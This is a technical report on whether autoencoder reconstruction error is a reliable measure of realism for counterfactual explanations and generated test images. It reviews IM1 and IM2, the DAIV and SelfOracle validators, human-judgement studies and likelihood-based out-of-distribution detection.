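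The two versions of the prototype-guided search have the worst and best MNIST scores, 4.58 and 3.58. They changed the images by similar amounts, with absolute pixel changes summing to 54 and 49, and raised the classifier's confidence in the digit 4 by 0.43 and 0.41. The paper doesn't explain why their errors differ by a full point. Without an explanation, CounteRGAN's lead of 0.6 over white-box gradient descent is weak evidence that its images are more realistic. The reported 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.01 cover only the variation between test images, not the variation from retraining the autoencoder.

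Nemirovsky and colleagues conclude that both versions of CounteRGAN generate the most realistic digits. Their table supports this for the white-box version only. Among the black-box methods, CounteRGAN has the highest error on MNIST, and the prototype-guided search has the lowest error on all three datasets.

The counterfactuals' score of 3.58 isn't directly comparable to the 3.89 for real digits, because 3.89 is an average over all ten digits and every counterfactual was supposed to be a 4. If real 4s had an average error of 3.5, for example, the counterfactuals would be slightly worse than real 4s, despite scoring better than the average for all digits. The paper doesn't report the error for real 4s.

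Another useful baseline is a method that returns every input unchanged. Its average error would equal that of the real test data, so it would beat six of the seven entries in the table on MNIST and six on the diabetes data. It would be useless as a counterfactual method, because the classifier's predictions would stay the same. A realism score is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate and the size of the changes.

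On the diabetes data, the narrow reference range makes the scores imprecise. The confidence interval for white-box gradient descent (±0.24) runs from 19% to almost 100% of the way to noise. The standard GAN scores far worse than noise, so noise is not an upper limit. A record with extreme values can reconstruct worse than Gaussian noise, which consists mostly of moderate values, and the GAN made the largest changes of any method on this dataset.

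On COMPAS, the standard GAN has the lowest error, 0.57 against 0.87 for real defendants. Its confidence interval is ±0.00, which suggests that its outputs were nearly identical, as they were on MNIST. It may have settled on one record that the autoencoder reconstructs easily. The paper prints one example from each method, all starting from a defendant with three prior offences. The GAN subtracts four, which leaves the defendant with minus one. Nemirovsky and colleagues point out the negative count in the gradient-descent example but not in the GAN's. One example can't show how common such errors were, but it shows that the method with the best average realism score could produce an impossible record.

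### IM1 and IM2

The IM1 and IM2 metrics of Van Looveren and Klaise rely on plain autoencoders trained on different classes. Call them $r_{\text{new}}$ for the new class, $r_{\text{old}}$ for the original class and $r_{\text{all}}$ for all classes together. For a counterfactual $x'$,

$$\mathrm{IM1} = \frac{\|x' - r_{\text{new}}(x')\|^2}{\|x' - r_{\text{old}}(x')\|^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{IM2} = \frac{\|r_{\text{new}}(x') - r_{\text{all}}(x')\|^2}{\|x'\|_1 + \epsilon}.$$

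The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\|x'\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute feature values. Lower values are better for both metrics. The false 3 that still looked like a 5 had an IM2 of 0.15, against 0.12 for the counterfactual 6 that Van Looveren and Klaise considered interpretable. The two reconstructions of the false 3 differed because the all-class autoencoder turned it into a clear 5, which the autoencoder for 3s could not do.

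"Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes" uses IM1 and IM2 to compare versions of its own search method, with 1,500 MNIST counterfactuals per version. A basic search with neither an autoencoder nor prototypes had an average IM1 of 1.56. Adding a penalty on reconstruction error lowered it to 1.36, and adding prototypes instead lowered it to 1.16. IM2 hardly changed with the penalty (0.165 to 0.160) but fell to 0.109 with prototypes. In the paper's examples, the counterfactuals made with prototypes also look clearer.

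Both formulas can give unrealistic inputs good scores. IM1 is a ratio, so it is close to 1 whenever both autoencoders reconstruct an input equally badly. If a picture of a shirt had an error of 50 under each, its IM1 would be 1.00, slightly better than the 1.04 of the interpretable 6. IM2 never compares the counterfactual with its reconstruction, so it is zero if both autoencoders turn a meaningless scribble into the same 3.

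### Audits of the two metrics

The broadest audit is by Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*. They ran three methods whose results looked clearly different and checked whether the metrics ranked them as a viewer would. The methods had to turn MNIST digits into a randomly chosen target digit, and add or remove makeup in CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs. Gradient descent made tiny changes that looked like an adversarial attack. The prototype-guided search made larger changes that usually looked no better. A generative method made the largest and most convincing changes.

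The audit also includes an "oracle" score, the share of counterfactuals on which a second classifier agrees with the one being explained. The two should often disagree when a change exploits a quirk of one classifier. Below, the size of a change is the sum of two standard distances between the original and the counterfactual.

| | Gradient descent | Prototype-guided | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
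| **MNIST** | | | |
| IM1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| IM2 × 100 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Oracle score | 73% | 38% | 93% |
| Size of change | 16 | 43 | 99 |
| **CelebA-HQ** | | | |
| IM1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| IM2 × 100 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Oracle score | 83% | 33% | 90% |
| Size of change | 147 | 344 | 684 |

On MNIST, both metrics correctly rank the generative method first. On the photographs, all three methods score nearly the same, and the slight differences rank them wrongly, with the smallest changes scoring best on both metrics and the most convincing ones scoring worst.

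IM1 and IM2 can be misleading for single images, even on MNIST. Hvilshøj and colleagues show a 1 turned into a 7 and into a 0. The two results look about equally realistic, but the 7 has half the IM1 of the 0, perhaps because a 0 has more white pixels to reconstruct. In another pair, an almost black image has a better (lower) IM2 than a recognisable 8. They also found that darkening an image lowers its IM2. This is a form of the effect seen with foreign datasets, where simpler images are easier to reconstruct.

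IM2 also depends on the range of the pixel values. The figures above use pixels scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the same counterfactuals to between 0 and 1 and retrained the autoencoders, IM2 × 100 rose to 2.46, 1.94 and 1.47. The order of the methods stayed nearly the same, but the prototype-guided search on the first scale (0.53) appears to beat the generative method on the second (1.47).

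Much of this shift comes from the denominator of IM2. On the 0-to-1 scale, black pixels add nothing to it, and the pixels of an average MNIST digit sum to about 100. On the shifted scale, each black pixel adds 0.5, and the sum is above 350. IM2 would therefore be at least three times smaller on the shifted scale even if the reconstructions were equally good. Hvilshøj and colleagues note that two papers, one using each scale, report IM2 values that differ by a factor of about ten.

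A weakness of this audit is that Hvilshøj and colleagues judged by eye which images were realistic, and the generative method was their own earlier work. The finding that IM1 barely separates visibly different photographs depends little on that judgement, but a claim about which method is best would depend on it heavily.

Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, tested IM1 and IM2 by training the autoencoders on MNIST, then scoring real MNIST digits of the target class and random images from EMNIST, a related dataset of handwritten characters. IM1 differed significantly between the two groups, but IM2 did not, so they dropped IM2. A significant difference between averages does not mean that IM1 is reliable for a single image.

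They then used IM1 to compare their own method with the prototype-guided search and an adversarial attack designed to change as few features as possible. Each figure is an average over ten runs on 100 test inputs.

| Dataset | Adversarial attack | Prototype-guided | Schut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer | 1.06 | 2.81 | 0.89 |
| Boston housing | 1.50 | 2.55 | 0.85 |

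The attack ties with the prototype-guided search on MNIST and easily beats it on the two tabular datasets, although Schut and colleagues state that the attack doesn't generate realistic explanations. They take the results as evidence for their own method, which has the best score in every row. But if an adversarial attack can score better on IM1 than a method designed for realism, their method's lead is also less convincing. Their example images are better support, since the digits look more like the target class, though they are rougher than real handwriting.

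In the breast-cancer row, Schut and colleagues obtained an IM1 of 2.81 for Van Looveren and Klaise's method, three times the 0.94 that Van Looveren and Klaise had reported. The original test used only 19 records, but repeating it with 19 records and the original code and settings did not reproduce the 0.94. Each group trains its own autoencoders, and Hvilshøj and colleagues knew of no public ones that all groups could use. It isn't clear whether the discrepancy comes from the counterfactuals or from the autoencoders that scored them.

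Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti (2021), in *DA-DGCEx*, reached the opposite view of IM1 and IM2. They compared their method with the prototype-guided search on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. The two methods had almost the same IM1 (1.21 and 1.20), but theirs had a better IM2 (0.091 against 0.120). They also showed two pairs of images in which the prototype-guided result looks worse and has a worse IM2 but a much better IM1. They concluded that a low IM1 often does not indicate a more interpretable image.

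The check by Schut and colleagues is stronger evidence on IM2 than the two examples Labaien and colleagues chose, because it compares whole groups of images from known sources. Labaien and colleagues also prefer the metric on which their own method wins. Their examples do show that IM1 can fail on individual digits, which is consistent with the 7 and the 0 in the audit by Hvilshøj and colleagues.

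### Why tiny changes score well

An adversarial change is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong label. The reconstruction error often misses such changes for a simple geometric reason. Write $e(x) = \|x - r(x)\|$ for the unsquared error, and suppose that the autoencoder stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, so that $\|r(x') - r(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$. If the counterfactual $x'$ is at distance $d$ from the original $x$, the triangle inequality gives

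$$|e(x') - e(x)| \;\le\; \|x' - x\| + \|r(x') - r(x)\| \;\le\; (1 + L)\,d.$$

A counterfactual very close to a real input therefore has nearly the same error as that input, however unnatural the change is. In the example of two one-dimensional clusters, the ideal network stretches distances by at most a factor of 2.24, at the midpoint between the clusters. Shifting an input by 0.1 can then change the error by at most 0.324. The squared error can change by at most $2e(x)k + k^2$, where $k = (1+L)d$, so it also changes little when $d$ is small.

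The classifier is different because a tiny change in the input can flip its label. An adversarial attack searches for directions in which the classifier's output changes quickly, and there is no particular reason to expect the autoencoder's output to change quickly in those directions too. An attack on both networks could exploit a large $L$ in the autoencoder, but more likely to lower the error than to raise it.

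In practice the rise is often far below the bound, because real images already have some error. If an edit of length $d$ is perpendicular to the existing error and the network removes it completely, the new error is $\sqrt{e(x)^2 + d^2}$. Real MNIST digits have an average error of 3.89, and an edit of length 0.5 would raise that by only 0.03. Raising it to 4.56, the score of white-box gradient descent, would take an edit of length about 2.4. Even though the network removes this edit completely, the score is only 8% of the way from the real-digit average to the score for noise.

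IM1 should handle tiny changes better. If the autoencoder for 3s has an error of 6 on a real 5 and the one for 5s has an error of 2, the ratio is 3. A tiny change barely affects either error, so a 5 altered just enough to be classified as a 3 still gets a poor score, close to the original ratio. But if both autoencoders reconstruct everything about equally well, the ratio is near 1 from the start, and IM1 no longer penalizes tiny changes. This appears to have happened on CelebA-HQ, where faces with and without makeup are so similar that an autoencoder trained on either kind can reconstruct both.

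### Circular evaluation

Some methods, such as the 2018 search by Dhurandhar and colleagues, lower an autoencoder's reconstruction error while constructing a counterfactual. This gives them an advantage when researchers judge the result by an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

An example constructed for this report shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each candidate's error is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one for how unrealistic the candidate is and one for a quirk of the particular network. If a search finds a candidate whose error is 4 points below average, then on average 2 of those points come from greater realism and 2 from the quirk. A second autoencoder with unrelated quirks would, on average, show the correct improvement of 2 points.

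Hvilshøj and colleagues used separate autoencoders for evaluation. This helps less when the evaluation autoencoder is similar to the one used in the search for counterfactuals, because both are likely to give low errors to blurred or nearly empty images. A search that finds such images will do well on both.

Labaien and colleagues trained a generator network to produce counterfactuals directly, and they tested the method with and without a penalty on the error of an all-class autoencoder. The penalty lowered IM1 from 1.40 to 1.21 and IM2 from 0.112 to 0.091. However, IM2 is itself computed with an all-class autoencoder, and the paper describes only one autoencoder design without saying whether the same network was used for both the penalty and IM2. Many of the digits do look clearer, so part of the improvement may be real, but the scores aren't enough to determine how much.

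A reconstruction penalty does not guarantee a good score. When Van Looveren and Klaise added one to their prototype-guided search, IM1 worsened from 1.16 to 1.21 and IM2 from 0.109 to 0.126. The penalty used an all-class autoencoder, while IM1 uses two class-specific ones, so the search optimized something different from what IM1 measures. Their breast-cancer experiment avoided this mismatch because the search used no autoencoder. It found prototypes from distances between records, and IM1 still fell from 2.07 to 0.94. Schut and colleagues could not reproduce this result, which would otherwise be the best evidence for the method.

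In the CounteRGAN comparison, the prototype-guided search may have had an advantage on the realism measure. Nemirovsky and colleagues ran the search from a public software library where the reconstruction penalty is optional, and they don't say whether they switched it on. If they did, the search was directly penalized for reconstruction error, while CounteRGAN has no such penalty and relies on its discriminator to keep outputs realistic.

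### Whether the measure can rank methods

One defence of reconstruction error is that it only has to rank methods roughly correctly, quickly and without human effort. The comparison on MNIST involved 70,000 counterfactuals. A person rating them at ten seconds each would need more than 190 hours, whereas an autoencoder needs one pass per image. Scoring every output also prevents researchers from choosing only their best examples.

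IM1 and IM2 require more training because they need an autoencoder for each class as well as one for all classes together. MNIST therefore needs eleven networks. A dataset with 1,000 classes would need 1,001, and each single-class autoencoder would be trained on only a small part of the data.

Some evidence suggests that the rankings are stable. Hvilshøj and colleagues trained ten sets of evaluation networks on MNIST from different random starting weights, and the differences between methods remained statistically significant for IM1 and IM2. This supports using the metrics to compare averages on simple images within one study. All ten sets had the same design, so the test doesn't show whether the differences would remain with a different one.

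The CelebA-HQ results show that a stable ranking can still be wrong. The two metrics, IM1 and IM2, can also disagree. Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the same three methods on FakeMNIST, a dataset in which a few pixels in the top left corner determine the label, rather than the digit. The best counterfactual changes only those pixels. The generative method did this and correctly scored best on both metrics. The prototype-guided search came second on IM1 (1.03 against 1.22 for gradient descent), while gradient descent came second on IM2 (0.49 against 1.23 for the prototype-guided search, both multiplied by 100).

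The defence is therefore strongest when the methods make changes of similar size, the images are simple, and the gap in scores is large. Comparing a method that barely changes its inputs with one that redraws them is much riskier, because the first method's outputs stay close to real inputs, which already have low errors. Reporting the score of the unchanged inputs, the size of the changes, and the error on real members of the target class would reveal most of the problems above without requiring new networks or human raters.

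### Current use

Reconstruction metrics are still among the standard metrics. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations of AI models and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. They value automatic metrics for saving time and money but regard human evaluation as the gold standard for judging whether an explanation helps people.

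The entry for IM1 and IM2 in an online catalogue by DFKI, the German research centre where the review's authors work, warns that training many autoencoders takes a lot of computation and that some classes may reconstruct better than others. It also cites Hvilshøj and colleagues as showing that autoencoders can be sensitive to small perturbations. The audit found that tiny unrealistic changes often leave a good score intact. This is nearly the reverse of what a reader might take "sensitive" to mean, which is that a tiny change might ruin a good score.

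Newer methods still use autoencoders to make counterfactuals. In *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, Duell and Fan (2026) designed their method to produce counterfactuals that keep their new label when the classifier is retrained on more data. They apply it to small chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal, and to the breast-cancer table. To keep the counterfactuals plausible, the search also maximises a score from a variational autoencoder, which is higher when the network reconstructs the input well and lower when the input's code is unusual.

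The second part improves on a plain reconstruction penalty because it also penalises distant inputs that reconstruct perfectly, like (100, 100) in the earlier PCA example. Under a variational autoencoder's standard normal prior, a code 10 standard deviations from the centre has a natural log density 50 lower than a code at the centre. Like the Mahalanobis distance, the second part is less effective against an unrealistic blend of two classes. The same circularity applies to Duell and Fan's X-rays, so a low reconstruction error would be weak evidence that they are realistic.

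## Studies that compare the error with human judgement

The audits of IM1 and IM2 relied on second classifiers and visual inspection by the researchers. Researchers in software testing paid hundreds of people to judge generated images and compared their answers with an autoencoder's error. The assessors judged validity, meaning whether they could confidently label an image, rather than realism.

Testers need such a check because a typical tool slightly changes an image with a known label and reports a failure when the classifier's prediction changes. If the changed image is unrecognisable, no prediction would be right, so the reported failure is not evidence of a fault.

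Invalid images also waste developers' time, and they can make a set of tests look more thorough than it is. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) illustrates this with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. In one case, 100 valid images activated 69% of the neurons in a small digit classifier, and adding 100 invalid ones raised the total to 81%.

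### Setting the threshold

A validator needs a cut-off to accept or reject individual images. The two validators that researchers have compared with human judgement both use a variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data, but they set the cut-off differently.

DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation), the method of Dola and colleagues, has a decoder that gives each pixel a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ instead of a single value. Its score is essentially the log probability of the original image under that output:

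$$\log p(x) = -\sum_i \left[\frac{(x_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_i^2)\right].$$

A higher score means a better reconstruction. Because of the division by $\sigma_i^2$, an error lowers the score more where the network predicts little variation. For example, an error of 0.05 lowers the score by 12.5 at a pixel with $\sigma_i = 0.01$, such as one in a background that is always black, but by only 0.03 at a pixel with $\sigma_i = 0.2$.

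DAIV needs a set of known anomalies to set its threshold. Dola and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST as the anomalies for MNIST, and CIFAR-10 for the house numbers in SVHN. They scored the real images and the anomalies, then chose the threshold with the highest F-measure, which balances wrongly rejected real images against wrongly accepted anomalies. The best F-measures were 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN, where 1 is perfect. They avoided CIFAR-10 as training data because of the known problem with house numbers.

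SelfOracle needs no anomalies. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed it to warn a self-driving car that the camera image is unlike its training data. They compute the mean squared error of each training image and fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the results. The user chooses a false-alarm rate $\epsilon$, the share of real images that the validator may wrongly reject. The threshold is then

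$$\theta = F^{-1}(1 - \epsilon),$$

where $F(e)$ is the probability, under the fitted curve, of an error no larger than $e$.

For one set of driving images, the fitted curve had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error was 15/392, or 0.038. Under this distribution, 1% of errors exceed 0.065, so with a 1% false-alarm rate SelfOracle would reject any image whose error is more than about 1.7 times the average. With a 0.01% false-alarm rate, the threshold rises to 0.086.

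The false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many bad inputs get through. With one driving network, lowering SelfOracle's target rate from 5% to 1% reduced false alarms in normal conditions from 4.2% to 0.3%. But SelfOracle then warned of only 55% of the crashes and departures from the road, down from 76%.

### A comparison with 220 assessors

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested DAIV and SelfOracle on images from five generators. DeepXplore changes an image's brightness or adds patches to it, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a generative network. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points.

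The three classification tasks were MNIST and SVHN, which contain digits, and ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which produced none for ImageNet because it had no suitable way to represent photographs. The starting label was always 5 for the digit tasks and pizza for ImageNet, and every generated image changed the classifier's prediction. SelfOracle's false-alarm rate was 0.01%.

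Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each digit image, people chose one of the ten digits or "Not a handwritten digit/house number". For ImageNet, they could choose the expected class, the class the classifier had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Two people judged each image, and everyone had to pass an attention check. Riccio and Tonella discarded images if the two people disagreed on whether they were valid, which left 914 of the 1,080.

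The validators classified 84% of the generated images as valid, averaged over the tasks and both validators. Their results matched the assessors' judgements on 78% of the images that remained, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. However, the assessors judged most of those images valid, so a validator that labelled every image valid would have scored 88%, averaged in the same way.

In the table, the share of images that people found valid is also the score for always answering "valid".

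| Task | Generator | Valid to people | DAIV agreement | SelfOracle agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 11% | 16% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| | Sinvad | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| | DeepJanus | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 46% | 75% |
| | DLFuzz | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| | Sinvad | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 80% | 81% |
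| | DeepJanus | 61% | 39% | 38% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Sinvad | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither validator beats the constant answer in any row. On ImageNet they tie with it because they accepted every image.

A filter with low accuracy can still be useful if it removes most of the invalid images. According to the published counts, people found 95 of the 914 images invalid. SelfOracle rejected 29 of these, along with 107 valid images. DAIV rejected 40, along with 216 valid ones. Filtering with either validator would have lowered the share of invalid images from 10.4% to about 8.4%, but SelfOracle would also have removed 13% of the valid images, and DAIV 26%.

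SelfOracle and DAIV made even their correct rejections largely without distinguishing valid from invalid images within a group. All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were house numbers from DeepJanus, and it rejected 75 of the 76 images in that group. DAIV rejected all 76, which accounts for 30 of its 40 correct rejections. The other ten were house numbers from DeepXplore, where DAIV rejected 63% of the invalid images and 60% of the valid ones.

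Reconstruction error ranked DeepXplore's handwritten digits nearly backwards. SelfOracle accepted all 18 images that people found invalid and rejected 60 of the 75 that they found valid. All 18 therefore had lower errors than any of those 60, so a threshold low enough to reject the invalid digits would also have rejected the 60 valid ones. The AUROC for this group is at most 0.20 (15/75).

Riccio and Tonella mention that DeepXplore's brightness changes made some digits almost completely black or white. An almost black image is very easy for a network trained on MNIST to reconstruct, which may explain some of the accepted images.

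These results come from the easier images, because images on which the assessors disagreed were discarded. The assessors agreed on about 96% of the MNIST images but only 73% of the house numbers, which are small and often blurred. Some of the remaining "invalid" house numbers may be no harder to read than real ones, but the surveys included no set of unaltered house numbers for comparison.

### Why people and validators disagree

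Riccio and Tonella identify two limits of the validators. One is that they can accept invalid images when the dataset contains a great variety of detail. A network trained on ImageNet learns so many edges, textures and colours that it can reconstruct almost any image from them. Human assessors agreed on the validity of ten Sinvad images for ImageNet, and judged four of them invalid. Riccio and Tonella describe one such image as an incoherent patch of unrelated elements, but its details were familiar to the network and both validators accepted it.

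In this case, Riccio and Tonella chose the celebrity faces in CelebA as DAIV's anomaly set, following the advice to pick a dataset with different categories. The network also reconstructed many of the faces well, so the scores of real images and anomalies overlapped and no threshold separated them properly. They conclude that the anomalies should also differ from the real images in their low-level features, which is hard to arrange when the real images contain nearly every such feature.

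The error can also be a poor guide for simple images that differ from the training data in ways people ignore. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so slight noise there makes an image unusual without making it harder to read. DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 digits, although people found all 99 valid and SelfOracle accepted them all. DAIV may have rejected them partly because it heavily penalises errors in predictable pixels. DeepJanus's house numbers are pure black and white, unlike the colour photographs in SVHN, but people could still read 46 of the 76.

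DAIV's threshold separated handwritten digits from clothing almost perfectly. On generated digits, the same kind of network with the same anomaly set matched human judgements only 67% of the time. Accuracy at separating real images from a different dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well a validator will classify altered versions of real images.

Some of these disagreements matter less than others for a realism measure. A digit on a speckled background is valid but unrealistic for MNIST, so a realism measure should reject it. Many of the validators' false rejections are of this kind. The incoherent ImageNet images are a more serious problem because they are both invalid and unlike real photographs.

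The same distinction explains an apparent conflict with the earlier study. Dola and colleagues used DAIV on tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third generator, DeepConcolic, and found 42% of them invalid on average, including every test from DeepConcolic. By "invalid" they mean outside the training distribution, and they had no human assessors, so the 42% is an estimate of how many tests are unusual. The estimate also depends on the network used. DAIV classed 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's MNIST images as invalid for three of the four classifiers, while PixelCNN++, a network that estimates an image's probability directly, classed all of them as invalid. Yet in the later study, people recognised a digit in every DLFuzz image on which they agreed.

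None of these comparisons used a denoising autoencoder, so they are only indirect evidence about it, but the problem with background noise should affect denoising autoencoders too. Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on images with imperceptible noise added. This could help a network that learns to reproduce the noise, but a denoising autoencoder learns to remove it, and whatever it removes adds to the direct error.

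Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel moves an MNIST image by about 2.8. If the network removes all of it, the average error for real digits would rise from 3.89 to roughly 4.79, by the earlier formula for perpendicular edits. That is higher than the average for any counterfactual method that Nemirovsky and colleagues tested on MNIST, although anyone could still read the digits.

### Valid images with the wrong label

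A recognisable image can still be a bad test. If a tool turns a 5 into a clear 1 and the classifier labels it 1, the classifier is right, but the tool reports a failure because the expected label is still 5.

Valid images of house numbers (SVHN) often lost their original label. People found 90% of Sinvad's SVHN images valid, and both validators accepted all of them, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. An average of 38% of valid SVHN images kept their label across the five generators. On MNIST the share ranged from 54% for Feature Perturbations to 99% for DLFuzz, and on ImageNet it was at least 83% for every generator.

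The validators can't detect these changes because their autoencoders are trained on images of all classes, and a clear 1 fits that data as well as a clear 5. Counterfactuals have the opposite requirement, because the image is supposed to change class. The error from a single autoencoder trained on all classes doesn't show whether the class has changed, so Van Looveren and Klaise used one autoencoder per class.

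### Images edited or generated by diffusion models

In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) tested reconstruction error on a more balanced set of images. A company that inspects power lines had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to photographs of equipment on utility poles in South Korea. Two trained labellers compared each edited image with the original, and company experts then checked that the edit had not added or hidden a defect. The study excluded images on which the labellers disagreed. Of the 6,493 that remained, 54% were valid.

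The criteria for a valid image came closer to testing realism than simply asking for a label would have. Labellers had to reject images with unnatural lighting, extreme colours, distorted textures or objects that made no sense in the scene.

Ghobari and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on the original photographs and chose the error threshold that best matched the labels on some of the edited images. They compared this threshold with a classifier that combines the error with twelve other measures, most of which compare the edited image with its original. They also used 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 images, 81% of them valid. The combined classifier's accuracy was on average 15% higher than the threshold's across the two datasets. Asking people to label the images the classifier was uncertain about added another 7.5%, for an average accuracy of 97%.

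These figures imply an average accuracy of roughly 74% to 79% for reconstruction error alone, depending on whether the gains are percentage points or relative increases. Labelling every image "valid" would score about 67%. This is better evidence for the error than Riccio and Tonella's comparison, although the threshold benefited from human labels from the same dataset. The error's main weakness was again that it accepted invalid images. It also accepted even more of the valid images than the combined classifier did.

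In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) asked 364 people to judge images that a variational autoencoder, a GAN or a diffusion model had generated to fool a classifier. They left out automated validators because these ignore changes of label, so they did not measure how often validators agree with people. The table shows how much the share of valid images varies, using the percentage that both assessors found valid when the generators made their larger changes.

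| Task | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74% | 70% | 40% |
| SVHN | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 32% | 62% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 100% | 84% | 94% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 80% | 87% | 100% |

A validator that accepted every image would score very well on the diffusion model's pizzas and very badly on its house numbers. An agreement rate such as 78% therefore depends on the mix of images tested. So many of the diffusion model's handwritten digits and house numbers are invalid that they would be a harder test for reconstruction error than most of the images Riccio and Tonella used.

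A direct test of realism would ask people whether an image looks like a real member of the dataset. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They studied whether people who were not machine-learning experts could tell counterfactual frames of Atari video games from frames the game had produced. Scoring the same frames with a denoising autoencoder would show whether its error rises as people become more likely to spot a fake.

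## How other checks compare

Reconstruction error is one of several automatic checks on whether an input fits the data distribution. Others estimate the density directly, measure the distance to real examples, or train a classifier to tell generated inputs from real ones. Some of them fail on the same inputs as reconstruction error, so two checks can give the same wrong result.

### Likelihood

The most obvious alternative is to train a model of the density and look up its value at the input, known as the likelihood. One such model is a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into images. Each image $x$ corresponds to exactly one noise vector $z$, and

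$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) - \log \left|\det J(z)\right|.$$

The first term is the log density of the noise vector. The second accounts for how much the network stretches the space around it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10 photographs and found that it assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits and the photographs 3.46. An image of this size has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical house number had about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical photograph. A flow trained on clothing likewise assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, which averaged 1.83 bits compared with 2.96 for clothing. Variational autoencoders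 and PixelCNNs, which predict an image one pixel at a time, failed in the same way.

A flow trained on house numbers, though, does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. The plain autoencoder of Graham and colleagues did very well in one direction and very badly in the other on these same datasets. Switching from reconstruction error to likelihood therefore does not solve the problem with simple images.

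### Three explanations and their remedies

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, because it accounted for most of the house-number images' advantage in likelihood. But flows with a constant stretching term had the same problem. They could partly explain the gap in those flows by the foreign images' lower variance.

A model can assign higher density to foreign data than to real data because the foreign data vary less. Suppose a model has learned a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions perfectly, and the foreign data have the same centre but half the standard deviation. The average log density is then 294 nats higher for the foreign data than for the real data, because the foreign data lie closer to the peak.

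Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the failure of likelihood to image complexity. They took images of pure noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single flat colour. The likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the images became simpler. Across twelve datasets, the likelihood under such models correlated at about −0.95 with the image's PNG file size. File size alone separated house numbers from photographs about as badly as likelihood did, with an AUROC of 0.077 for file size and 0.083 for likelihood.

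Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, also in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A high score means that the model needs many more bits to encode the image than a general-purpose compressor does. An image can take few bits under one model but even fewer under a model that fits it better. For example, the flow trained on photographs needs 2.39 bits per dimension for house numbers, while a flow trained on house numbers needs only 2.06. Nobody can train a specialist model for every kind of foreign input, so Serrà and colleagues use a compressor as a general substitute.

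With a flow and the FLIF compressor, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on house numbers and from 0.024 to 1.000 on flat-coloured images. The choice of compressor can matter a lot. For a flow trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The correction also helps much less when the foreign images resemble the real ones. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, the AUROC was 0.736 with the flow and 0.535 with a PixelCNN. Counterfactuals usually resemble the real data even more closely than these photographs do.

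A model trained on photographs never generates images of house numbers, even though it gives them a higher likelihood than photographs. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) argues that this happens because probability is density multiplied by volume, and simple images occupy a region with very little volume.

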